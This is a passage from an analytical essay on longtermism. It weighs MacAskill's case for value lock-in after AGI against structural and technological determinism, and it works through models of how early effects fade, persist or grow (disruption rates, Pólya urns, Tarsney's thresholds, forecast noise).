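Past cases in which one source of change was missing are more informative. Finnveden and colleagues mention Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. If MacAskill is right, we should find other customs and regimes that lasted while something protected them from rivals, new technology or changes of leadership, and that changed soon after the protection ended. Effects should also last longer as more of these sources of change disappear.

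In the railway lottery, the gap between winning and losing towns would usually shrink over the centuries. But if something froze the towns' positions in a particular year, those ahead would stay ahead. A small lead in that year would matter more than a much larger lead a century earlier.

Once AGI exists, the view would gain support if governments replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that no later leader could retrain, or if the leading country's advantage kept growing. It would lose support if many countries had AGI and their governments and ideologies went on changing as quickly as before. A few stable centuries would not confirm it, because MacAskill's claim is about a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole life. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, uses "lock-in" more broadly, for stability that lasts centuries or longer.

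The foundation would then have good reason to spend its money before AGI arrives, trying to influence who controls the most powerful AI systems and what rules those systems enforce. It would also need to choose which rules to support more carefully than usual, because its successors might have no chance to correct a mistake.

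## The view that structural forces decide whatever individuals do

Spending money before AGI arrives, to influence who controls it, makes sense only if different people would use that control differently and the difference would last. The structural view holds that it would not last, because geography, technology and competition leave decision-makers so few workable options that very different early choices lead to the same long-run outcome and affect only when it arrives.

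Moore also expected different acts to lead to similar worlds, but only because he thought their effects become trivial. The structural view is the stronger claim that even a large disturbance, such as a ruler's death, sets off pressures that undo its effects.

### How competition narrows the choices

In 1806 Napoleon's conscript army crushed Prussia's at Jena. The Prussian king was wary of arming his whole people, but by 1814 his government had introduced universal conscription. If he had refused, Prussia would probably have stayed weak and states with conscript armies would have gained at its expense, so conscription would have spread either way.

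The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a general theory on this kind of pressure in 2015. Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society much more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as an insult, but Dafoe defended a version in which military and economic competition drives this process. In his account, a society may decline a useful technology or institution, but it then loses ground to societies that adopt it, until it copies them or they absorb it.

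A simple model shows how strong this pull can be. Let $q_t$ be the share of the world's resources that adopters control after $t$ years, and suppose the ratio of their resources to everyone else's grows by a fraction $s$ each year. Then

$$\frac{q_t}{1-q_t} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,(1+s)^t$$

| Adopters' yearly advantage $s$ | Years to go from 1% to 99% | Years to go from 10% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 6,800 |
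| 1% | 920 | 680 |
| 10% | 96 | 71 |

If a practice gives its adopters an advantage, they end up with nearly everything from any starting share above zero, and a starting share ten times larger only makes this happen sooner. But a practice with an advantage of 0.1 per cent a year would spread so slowly that it could easily become obsolete first.

Dafoe argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right, mainly because they study different scales. Someone who follows one factory for ten years will find managers, engineers and unions arguing over which machines to install, while someone who compares industrial countries over two centuries will find that all of them mechanised. The model also works only if rivals exist, at least one of them tries the new practice, and the practice's advantage does not depend on how many others have already adopted it.

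### The claim applied to AI

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make an unusually bold version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the valley floor. Inventions depend on earlier ones in what they call a tech tree. For example, nobody can build a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses. They conclude that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever we choose now.

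Barnett and colleagues think the AI tools many people hope for, which help workers without replacing them, can only be temporary. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect the same to hold for virtually every job, so any country that declined to use AI would quickly fall far behind. In their view, people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. The writers have a commercial interest in this conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job.

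Barnett and colleagues discuss apparent counterexamples, such as restrictions on nuclear power. They argue that countries could restrict it because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them despite international opposition. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning is harder to explain, since nobody has pursued it even though it seems feasible. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been possible for only about a generation.

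This reply fits the model, in which cloning would have a very small $s$. It also makes the theory difficult to refute, because after any successful refusal a determinist can say that the advantage was too small or too slow. A fair test would measure the advantage before the outcome is known. Even nuclear weapons are a mixed case. Germany and Japan could probably build them and have chosen not to, but both rely on American protection, which is a kind of substitute for having their own.

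### Inventions with more than one inventor

If inventions depend more on conditions than on inventors, different people should often make the same one at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such cases, including the calculus of Newton and Leibniz and the theory of natural selection of Darwin and Wallace. They listed 148 cases, according to You On AI Field Guide's *148 Simultaneous Inventions*. The psychologist Floyd Allport summarised Ogburn's reasoning two years later in *Social Change*. Ogburn argued that culture changes much faster than human biology, so biology cannot explain the change. He held that the existing culture supplies the materials and ideas for each invention, and that once they are available, someone will inevitably make it.

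Barnett and colleagues add more cases. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design.

These cases show that inventors are often replaceable. They are weaker evidence that an invention was bound to appear, because nobody can list the possible inventions that no one made. Suppose that in the decade after an invention becomes possible, the number of people who independently make it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with a mean of $\mu$. The chance that exactly $k$ people make it is

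$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

With $\mu = 1$, about 26 per cent of possible inventions have two or more inventors in that decade, enough for a long list, but 37 per cent have none. The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and held that multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science. For half of all successful inventions to have two or more inventors, $\mu$ only has to be about 1.26, and 28 per cent of possible inventions would still be unmade after the first decade. If the same chances recur every decade, fewer than 1 per cent remain unmade after fifty years. Frequent duplication therefore suggests that most inventions arrive eventually, but it leaves their dates uncertain by decades.

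Bell and Gray also worked in the same country and drew on the same physics. Their case shows that the telephone did not depend on either man, but it does not show that a world with a different scientific history would have had telephones. Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people developed farming independently in about a dozen regions after the climate stabilised at the end of the last Ice Age, and population growth and cities followed in many of them. Barnett and colleagues point to Hernán Cortés, who reached Mexico in 1519 and met a civilisation that had been separate from his own for over 10,000 years. Like Spain, the Aztec empire had irrigated fields, street grids, a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army.

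### One dimension of social complexity

A single pair of similar empires could be a lucky choice of example. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues looked for similarities systematically. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each: one where centralised states had appeared early, one where they had appeared late, and one in between. They identified the independent political unit that occupied each place at hundred-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to as late as 1900 in some places. This gave them 414 societies, from village communities to empires.

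With help from historians and archaeologists, they coded 51 variables in a databank named Seshat and combined them into nine characteristics. Three measure the size of the population, the territory and the largest city. The other six cover levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, types of text, and money.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of variables along which the cases differ most. A single dimension accounted for 77.2 per cent of the variance, although they had expected two, one for size and hierarchy and another for the rest. All nine characteristics contributed about equally to this dimension. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. If every pair had the same correlation $r$, the first dimension would account for $(1+8r)/9$ of the variance, so 77.2 per cent corresponds to a typical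 correlation of about 0.74.

They also tested whether the pattern holds across continents. They left out one region at a time, used the other regions to learn how each characteristic varies with the remaining eight, and then predicted the characteristics of societies in the omitted region. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The median score ranged from 0.08 for Southeast Asia to 0.91 for North America, and scores tended to be lowest in regions with few societies.

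Later work has strengthened the result. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, the historian Scheidel (2026) reports that Turchin's analysis of 536 societies puts the share at 79 per cent. He also describes a simulation by James Bennett that quite closely reproduces the pattern of state formation across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation uses very few parameters, ignores most cultural differences and includes no great leaders.

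In *History by the numbers?* (2018), Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe wanted the analysis by Turchin's team to include population density, and they expected a second dimension to matter more with better data. They also questioned the team's use of statistical estimates to fill gaps in the records. The team answered in *Reply to Tosh et al* that density is hard to interpret, since a small, simple society with rich food sources can be very dense, and that the main result holds under different treatments of missing data. The historian Bret Devereaux objects to the whole approach in his blog post *Fireside Friday* (2021), arguing that past societies are too complex and too poorly documented for the methods of physics.

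Independent data would help settle this, but little exists. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, and six of them draw on Seshat. Even with closely related data, the choice of method matters. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, grouped 271 past societies by similarity and found two clearly separate types, with five smaller groups inside them. Societies may therefore jump between two broad conditions more than they change gradually.

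The result shows that a society with a large population probably has officials, roads and writing too. The larger problem for the question of early decisions is that it doesn't show that every society grows large, or how soon. Scheidel names the Inca empire as a case that is hard to explain with Turchin's framework. The nine characteristics also leave out most of what people care about in the long-run outcome. They include whether a society had professional judges and whether anyone wrote philosophy, but not what the laws allowed or what the philosophy said, so a republic and a dictatorship could get the same score.

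### What similar technology leaves open

A difference in timing that looks small over 10,000 years can matter a great deal when two societies meet. Two years after Cortés arrived, his soldiers and their many Indigenous allies captured the Aztec capital, aided by a devastating smallpox epidemic. If Spain and the Aztecs were on the same path of development, Spain was further along it, with steel weapons and ocean-going ships. That lead helped decide who ruled Mexico for the next three centuries, and which language and religion most Mexicans have today.

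The order of inventions may also matter. In the tech tree, lenses must come before telescopes, but two inventions on separate branches can come in either order. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, argues that people can influence this order, a strategy known as differential technology development. They could, for example, try to develop fast vaccine production before anyone can cheaply design a new virus. Even if both technologies are inevitable, their order could determine how many people die.

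Kulveit raises a more basic objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he thinks it could become so, and that a civilisation acting deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. The failed bans that Barnett and colleagues describe are evidence that humanity could not do this in the past, but they are weaker evidence about a future in which, for example, governments can check much more reliably whether others are keeping an agreement.

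Even if automation is inevitable, that would also not determine who benefits from it. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but points out that when power is very unequal, some people's actions matter far more than others'. History could then depend heavily on what a few powerful people want, even if none of them could have prevented the technology that made them powerful.

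Determinists could reply that competition selects values too. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes a takeover by one power from a decentralised process in which competition makes the "fittest" values the most common, and he accepts that this process may eventually make values converge. MacAskill fears the same process because it would favour whichever ideologies produced the most military power. But competition acts on values only through what people do, so a democracy and a dictatorship that both adopted the most effective AI systems might compete equally well for centuries.

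The traits that competition rewards can also change. A ruler who needs millions of soldiers and workers has a practical reason to keep the population healthy and educated. Machines that did the fighting and the work would remove that reason, and states that neglected their citizens might then compete just as well as those that didn't. A determinist therefore has to show separately that the outcome is good. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by another technological determinist, criticizes the Mechanize essay for spending only a paragraph and a half on this and giving no evidence.

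Finally, competition can end because one state wins. If a single state adopts a technology and the others can't copy it in time, that state's share approaches 100 per cent in the model. Its rulers could then refuse further inventions without falling behind anyone, as Japan could give up guns while it was isolated. The structural forces that made leaders interchangeable during the contest would no longer constrain the winner, so one government's choices could last, as in MacAskill's account of concentrated power.

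### One destination or several

Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, provides a framework that separates these possibilities. He describes the state of the world at time $t$ by three quantities, $w_t = (p_t, c_t, a_t)$. Here $p$ is a list of the shares of power that different value systems hold, $c$ runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for perfect compromise between them, and $a$ runs from 0 for no technology to 1 for every technology that is physically possible. A rule $f$ then moves the world from one period to the next:

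$$w_{t+1} = w_t + f(w_t)$$

The world stops changing where $f$ is zero. Baumann finds many plausible resting points. Any one value system could hold all the power, which gives one resting point for each system. Several could share power permanently, with or without full cooperation. In any of these worlds, technology could be complete or stuck at a lower level. Extinction, where $a$ is zero, is another resting point.

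In these terms, Barnett and colleagues argue that $a$ will keep rising. Baumann also thinks technology tends to advance unless a catastrophe occurs, but this doesn't determine $p$ or $c$. Technology could have only one possible outcome while values and power have many.

Competition by itself can create several possible outcomes if an option works better when more people use it. Suppose a railway gauge gives its users an advantage when they control more than half of the world's resources and a disadvantage when they control less, because trains need to run on neighbours' tracks. If its users start with 51 per cent, everyone ends up using that gauge, and if they start with 49 per cent, nobody does. Competition ensures that everyone eventually uses the same gauge, but a tiny early difference determines which one. An agreement to refuse a dangerous technology might work similarly if most powers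 punished violators enough to outweigh what they gained by breaking it.

Baumann allows that the world may never settle into a permanent state. Values might go round in cycles or keep drifting, much as species have kept changing for billions of years without reaching an equilibrium. In 2020 he also found it hard to see how values could become locked in within the foreseeable future. If he is right, structural forces could dominate every period without ever bringing civilisation to a fixed end state.

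### What the view predicts

On the structural view, towns without stations in the railway lottery should fall behind at first. Those in good locations should later get stations anyway, or roads that serve them as well, while winners in poor locations lose their lead. Eventually a town's harbour, soil and distance from markets should predict its size, and knowing whether it won the lottery should not improve the prediction. Shiller would expect chance to make the outcomes for individual towns vary widely, but on the structural view the same towns should flourish almost every time if history were rerun.

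The view also predicts that the effects of large shocks will fade. A city destroyed in war should regain its former rank, and a country whose leader dies should soon follow much the same policies under a successor. It would count against the view if the whole world refused a technology for generations, provided researchers had shown beforehand that the technology offered a large, quick advantage. On this view, the foundation should not pay for attempts to stop such a technology, though it might still influence who gets it first or which safeguards exist when they do.

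If competition determines which technologies countries adopt but not their values, most of the uncertainty about how well people's lives go could remain even if every future invention were certain. We would then expect countries with different governments to adopt similar AI systems for production and war but still treat their people differently. A stricter determinist would expect those differences to disappear too, or the countries that kept them to fall behind.

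On this view, competition limits how much individuals matter, so leaders' decisions should matter more in isolated countries, monopolies and dominant empires, which face fewer rivals. Harmful or useless customs should also last longer there.

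## How early effects fade, last or grow

Much of the disagreement between these views is about the disruption rate. Schwitzgebel's negligibility argument mostly treats this rate as constant, while MacAskill expects it to fall steeply after AGI. A modest difference in how the rate changes can determine whether an effect disappears within a few thousand years or lasts as long as civilisation.

### Shiller's two coins

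Shiller illustrates dissipation with two coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. You pick one and start tossing, switching coins whenever the one you are using lands on its less likely side, until you have made 100 tosses in total.

Every toss has a 2 per cent chance of reversing the direction. Take the chance that the latest toss matches the first coin's usual side, and subtract the chance that it doesn't. A reversal turns a match into a mismatch and a mismatch into a match, so each toss multiplies this difference by 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. The chance that the last toss matches the first coin is therefore

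$$\frac{1+0.96^{100}}{2} \approx 0.508$$

The last toss lands heads 50.8 per cent of the time if you start with the heads coin, and 49.2 per cent if you start with the tails coin. The probability shift is about 0.017. (Shiller's preprint gives less than 0.01, which is how far each figure is from even odds, but his point holds either way.) The shift halves about every 17 tosses and is less than 0.0003 after 200 tosses.

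The same reasoning works when the chance of reversal changes over time. If that chance is $r_k$ in period $k$, the probability shift that the starting choice still makes after $n$ periods is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-2r_k)$$

If the chance of reversal is constant and between 0 and 1, this product goes to zero. If every $r_k$ is below one half, the product stays above zero exactly when the $r_k$ add up to a finite number. A single period with an even chance of reversal makes the product zero permanently, however unlikely reversal is in the other periods.

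### How fast the rate has to fall

The table shows how much of the starting choice's influence remains in four cases that all begin with a 10 per cent chance of reversal. The probability shift measures this influence.

| Chance of reversal in period $k$ | Left after 10 periods | After 100 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.11 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | about $10^{-96{,}910}$ |
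| 10% divided by $k$ | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 10% divided by $k^2$ | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half the previous period's | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

When the chance is 10 per cent divided by $k$, it falls towards zero, but the influence still disappears eventually because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. This happens so slowly that a twentieth of the influence is left after a million periods. People could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same falling rate, depending on whether they care about the next million periods or about eternity.

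Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, found a similar condition for anything that can be lost only once, such as a species or the data on a hard drive. To have any chance of lasting forever, its yearly chance of survival has to rise towards certainty fast enough. He imagines storing data on drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another each year, and replaces any that fail. The data then have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever, and most of the danger comes in the first two years.

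This works only if the drives fail independently. If there is any constant yearly chance of a disaster that destroys all of them, such as a comet, the chance of lasting forever is zero again. A government that stored many copies of its founding AGI would have the same problem if every copy had the same flaw. Some shared dangers may arrive very late, like the alien competitors that Hanson expects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

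### Lock-in escape velocity

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a government might lower its own disruption rate. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. As long as each period gives the leaders the means to get through the next one, they never need a technology that guarantees their power forever.

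A group can also entrench more over time. It might begin by securing only its own position and later lock in particular laws. MacAskill thinks the American founders might turn out to have done something like this. Their constitution has helped some liberal values survive and gain power for about 250 years. If the United States reaches superintelligence first, and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have liked.

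MacAskill gives no probabilities for the successive periods, so these figures are illustrative and not his estimates. Twenty periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on last about 10.5 million years in total. If each period has a 10 per cent chance of reversal, the influence left at the end is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1 per cent. If the chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, about 65 per cent remains permanently. Most of that loss occurs in the first 30 years, after which 72 per cent is left.

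Early influence lasts much longer if each period is twice as long as the one before, even when the chance of reversal in each stays the same. A 10 per cent chance per decade would leave essentially no influence after 10 million years. With doubling periods, the same chance removes only a fifth of the remaining influence each time the total time doubles. The influence still falls towards zero, but if the chance of reversal per period is 1 per cent rather than 10, about two-thirds is left after 10 million years.

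These figures include cases where a deposed group returns to power. The chance that a group never loses power is about 12 per cent if the risk of overthrow stays at 10 per cent per period, and about 81 per cent if the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period.

The risk could fall this way for the reasons MacAskill gives for expecting fewer disruptions, such as the end of ageing and of foreign rivals. But the rulers first have to survive several decades of ordinary politics, during which they still have rivals and may die. The argument also holds only if their goals stay the same throughout, which Hanson doubts.

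Some things become more durable with age without anyone planning it. Lindy's law holds that the expected remaining life of something that doesn't wear out, such as a technology, is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long alien technologies might keep emitting signals, shows that lifetimes then follow a power law. If the expected remaining life is $a$ times the current age, the chance of lasting to twice that age is

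$$2^{-(1+1/a)}$$

Under Lindy's law, a 250-year-old institution expected to last another 250 years would have a one in four chance of reaching 500. However large $a$ (the ratio of expected remaining life to current age) is, the chance of doubling in age stays below one half, so fewer than one in a million such institutions would survive 20 doublings. Lock-in escape velocity therefore requires far more durability than Lindy's law implies. The lifetimes of past states could show whether governments have lasted even as long as the law predicts.

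### Forgetting, wandering and reinforcing

In the cases so far, later events either left the early effect alone or reversed it. In many other processes, later events add to the effect, and whether an early step still matters depends on how the additions combine.

In a mean-reverting process, a quantity that moves away from its usual level tends to return to it. A city's population might behave like this if its harbour and farmland can support only so many people. Suppose the gap between the population and its usual level shrinks by 10 per cent each year, and chance then adds a new disturbance. The effect of an early gain of 1,000 people would shrink to about 350 people after ten years and to less than one person after 70. On the structural view, most shocks fade in this way.

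In a random walk, each step goes up or down by one with equal probability, and the position is the sum of the steps, with no usual level to return to. If the first step goes up instead of down, the expected position is two higher after 100 steps, and still two higher after a million. Shiller's remark that the direction of the first step makes little difference to the expected final position is wrong as stated.

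The probability shift does fade. The walk is typically about 10 from where it began after 100 steps and about 1,000 away after a million, so a difference of two becomes hard to notice. The first step shifts the probabilities of the possible final positions by about 0.08 after 100 steps and by about 0.0008 after a million. Shiller's wider argument is about probability shifts, so his mistake about expectation doesn't weaken it. But decisions based on expectation can be very different from decisions based on probability shifts.

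In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines that the quality of a society's moral values follows a random walk. Raising those values by one step would raise their expected quality at every later date by one step, although they could still fall to any level. The benefit never shrinks if every step up does the same amount of good. If all that matters is whether the society is above some minimum standard, the benefit in each period shrinks over time, but the total keeps growing. For a society that starts exactly at that standard, a first step up instead of down leads, on average, to about 1,600 extra periods above it in the first million.

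Most social quantities have limits, however, and limits make the effect of a random walk's early steps fade. A group's share of power, for example, can't fall below zero or rise above 100%. Suppose the walk can't go above 10 or below −10, and stays where it is when a step would take it outside that range. The difference of two in the expected position then falls to about 0.8 after 100 steps and to less than 0.0001 after 1,000.

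In a Pólya urn, by contrast, early events make later events of the same kind more likely. George Pólya introduced it partly to model the spread of infectious disease. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back along with another of the same colour, and repeat. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* states that the share of red balls always settles towards a random level, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

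*Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) explains that the share of a colour is a martingale, which means that its expected value at any later time equals its value now. After the first draw, the urn holds two balls of one colour and one of the other, so the expected final share of red is either 2/3 or 1/3, a difference of 1/3. The hundredth draw leaves 102 balls in the urn, and whether that draw is red or not changes the expected final share by only 1/102.

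The share of variance settled after $n$ draws is $n/(n+2)$. The first draw settles a third, ten draws settle 83 per cent, and the next ninety settle only another 15 percentage points. These figures depend heavily on how many balls the urn holds when we start counting draws. If it holds 100 of each colour, settling half the variance takes 200 draws instead of two. The number of balls added per draw also matters. If every draw from the original urn adds ten balls instead of one, the first draw alone settles 83 per cent.

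The table shows what happens to an early difference of one unit in each of these processes. For the urn, the unit is one red ball. The variance is that of the number of red balls after 100 draws, so the first ten draws account for slightly more than 83 per cent of it.

| Process | What a difference of 1 at the first step becomes by step 100 | Share of the variance at step 100 settled by step 10 |
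|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting, keeping 90% of the distance each time | 0.00003 | 0.000000005 |
| Random walk without limits | 1 | 0.10 |
| Pólya urn starting with one ball of each colour | 34 | 0.85 |

Even in the urn, a little interference can eventually erase the effect of early draws. Suppose that in one draw out of ten, on average, you ignore the ball you drew and toss a fair coin to choose the colour of the new one. The share of red then drifts towards one half, whatever happened first. But about 71 per cent of the first draw's effect on the expected share remains after 100 draws, and 28 per cent after a million. Each coin toss changes the share less as the urn fills, so the effect fades about as slowly as it does when the chance of reversal is divided by $k$.

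The rules for a new technology may develop like the early draws from a Pólya urn, with each rule that a government adopts making similar rules more likely elsewhere. In that case, the foundation should pay for early work on the rules, because a small grant now could do more than a large one later. If the process is mean-reverting instead, the effect of an early grant would fade unless someone kept renewing the grant.

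*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that a sequence of draws from an urn has exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand and kept secret. If the final share of red is 80 per cent, an urn's early draws may have caused it, or a coin may have been biased towards red all along. No amount of data from one sequence can distinguish the two explanations. To do that, you would have to choose the first ball yourself or start again. In a new run, the same coin would again give about 80 per cent red, while a fresh urn would end with a different share.

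### Tarsney's threshold rates

Tarsney uses a constant disruption rate to work out how long an improvement has to last before it does more good than helping people now. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction, such as research on pandemics, would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. He counts only the benefits after that date.

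He deliberately assumes that the second gift achieves very little. He supposes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. People will work about $10^{16}$ hours in that time, and $1 million pays for about 20,000 of them, so its proportional share of that one percentage point is $2 \times 10^{-14}$.

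After the first thousand years, random events can cancel the gain. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere and build a civilisation in its place. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events occur at a rate of $r$ per year, the chance that none has occurred within $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$.

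If people stay on Earth, where their lives together are worth 6 billion healthy years a year, the expected gain is only about 0.00012 healthy years per year. It would have to last about 83 million years to match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, so the second gift is better only if the disruption rate is below about 0.000000012 per year.

In another version of the model, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a long-lasting gain is worth far more. The threshold is then about 0.000135 per year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. The table gives the value of the second gift as a multiple of the first.

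| Disruption rate per year | If people stay on Earth | If they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

These thresholds depend on the other assumptions. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in the risk of extinction, and life on Earth becomes a hundred times as valuable as it is today, the threshold for an Earth-bound civilisation rises to 0.006 per year, which few people would find demanding.

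In Tarsney's model, a change other than preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if the improvement lasts and the world without it stays worse. Suppose a good institution has a 1 per cent chance per century of collapsing, so that it lasts 10,000 years on average. If nobody founds it now, there is a 9 per cent chance per century that someone else will. The advantage of founding it now then shrinks by 10 per cent per century and halves in less than 700 years.

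Tarsney suspects that reforms of institutions and values have higher disruption rates than efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can more easily undo them or achieve them anyway. *Surely "lock-in" implies stability and persistence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he hardly argues for this. His suspicion fits ordinary reforms, but the objection is fair because he doesn't discuss MacAskill's mechanisms in detail, and these would give institutions the stability that reforms have lacked.

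Tarsney raises a related worry about survival itself. A civilisation could last for millions of years while its politics and morals kept moving between good and bad. Saving it would then make a lasting difference, but the expected value of that difference would be close to zero. Tarsney doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. A civilisation's value could still be much less persistent than its existence.

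### When nobody knows the rate

Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly because the assumption is unfavourable to longtermism. Like Chappell, he accepts that the danger of extinction might fall once people live around many stars. But the dangers that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new ones might replace any that are removed. MacAskill expects such surprises to stop at technological maturity, though nobody knows how far away that is.

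As the reply to Schwitzgebel showed, a small chance that the disruption rate is very low keeps the estimated chance of an effect lasting from shrinking to nothing. For the same reason, an unknown but constant rate behaves much like a falling one. Suppose you think the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million per year, which averages about 1 in 300. If 1,000 years pass without a disruption, your estimate should fall to about 1 in 20,000, even though the actual rate hasn't changed, because a high rate would probably have caused a disruption by then.

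Allowing for low disruption rates greatly strengthens the case for long-run planning, but makes it depend on tiny probabilities. Tarsney considers someone who gives large-scale space settlement only a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a disruption rate of one in a million per year or less another one in a thousand chance. With those probabilities, a donation to prevent extinction is about 47 times as valuable as one to public health. Nearly all of that value comes from the one in a million chance that settlement happens and the disruption rate is that low. Even then, the donation has only a $2 \times 10^{-14}$ chance of preventing extinction. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to be uneasy about decisions that depend on such tiny chances of enormous benefits, and he doesn't claim to have settled whether people should make them.

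### Signals that grow noisier with distance

An effect can also last a very long time without anyone knowing beforehand whether it will be good. Tarsney thinks ignorance is a more plausible obstacle to improving the long-term future than lack of power. Someone who knew the true chances of every result of every possible action could write a book telling key people what to do, and could persuade them to follow it by including new scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that came true.

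A simple model shows how growing ignorance reduces the value of a forecast. Suppose a donor begins with no reason to expect an act to do more good than harm at any future date, but thinks its effect could be large in either direction. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the donor's initial beliefs about that effect. The donor then commissions an estimate of the effect at date $t$, whose errors have variance $f(t)$, which grows with distance. If the effect and the errors both follow normal distributions, the donor should multiply the estimate by

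$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1+f(t)/\sigma^2}$$

The donor cares as much about people in the year 3000 as about people now. The estimate simply tells the donor less about them.

Suppose the variance of the errors is proportional to $t$ and equals $\sigma^2$ after 100 years. The donor then halves an estimate for 100 years ahead and divides an estimate for 1,000 years ahead by 11. A forecast of the same benefit every year forever would still be worth an unlimited amount, because these fractions shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. If the variance instead grows with the square of $t$, the same forecast is worth only about as much as 157 years of the benefit counted in full.

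How fast the error variance grows can change which of two programmes a donor should choose. Suppose one programme promises 100 healthy years of life annually for the next 70 years, and another promises 50 annually from year 200 to year 1,000. At face value, the earlier programme is worth 7,000 healthy years and the later one 40,000. If the error variance grows in proportion to time, the donor should value the earlier programme at about 5,300 and the later one at about 6,500. If it grows with the square of time, the earlier programme is worth about 6,100 and the later one about 1,800.

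Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth over long periods. Tarsney notes that studies of forecasting cover decades at most, and he knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead. Schwitzgebel distrusts even expert forecasts beyond five to ten years, but Tarsney points out that they stayed significantly better than chance in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's data. The donor also needs to know what difference the act will make. This is harder to check than a forecast of what will happen, because nobody sees what would have happened if the donor had chosen differently.

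The model is also a poor fit for attractors. In the model, each further year makes an act's effects harder to predict, but uncertainty can stop growing once a system has settled. Once the ball in MacAskill's roulette comparison has stopped, its position an hour later is as easy to predict as its position a minute later.

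## Experiments that run the same history more than once

We can't tell from a single history whether early accidents produced its outcome, just as we can't tell a Pólya urn from a biased coin by watching one run. Researchers can't rerun a civilisation, but they have rerun much smaller systems, including a music website, flasks of bacteria, artificial neural networks and groups of chatbots.

### Copying a history and disturbing one copy

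Researchers stop a system at some date $t$ and make two exact copies. They either change something small in one copy or leave both alone and let different chance events happen to each. They run both copies to the end, measure how far apart the outcomes are, and repeat this with many pairs and different values of $t$. If pairs copied early end up far apart and pairs copied later end up alike, something between those dates settled the outcome.

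When the copies differ only in the chance events that follow, the test measures the share of variance settled, for an observer who knows the exact state at $t$. Let $V$ and $V'$ be the outcomes of two copies made at that date. Given the state they share, the two outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so half their squared difference is, on average, the variance that was still unsettled. It follows that

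$$\text{share settled by } t = 1-\frac{E[(V-V')^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$$

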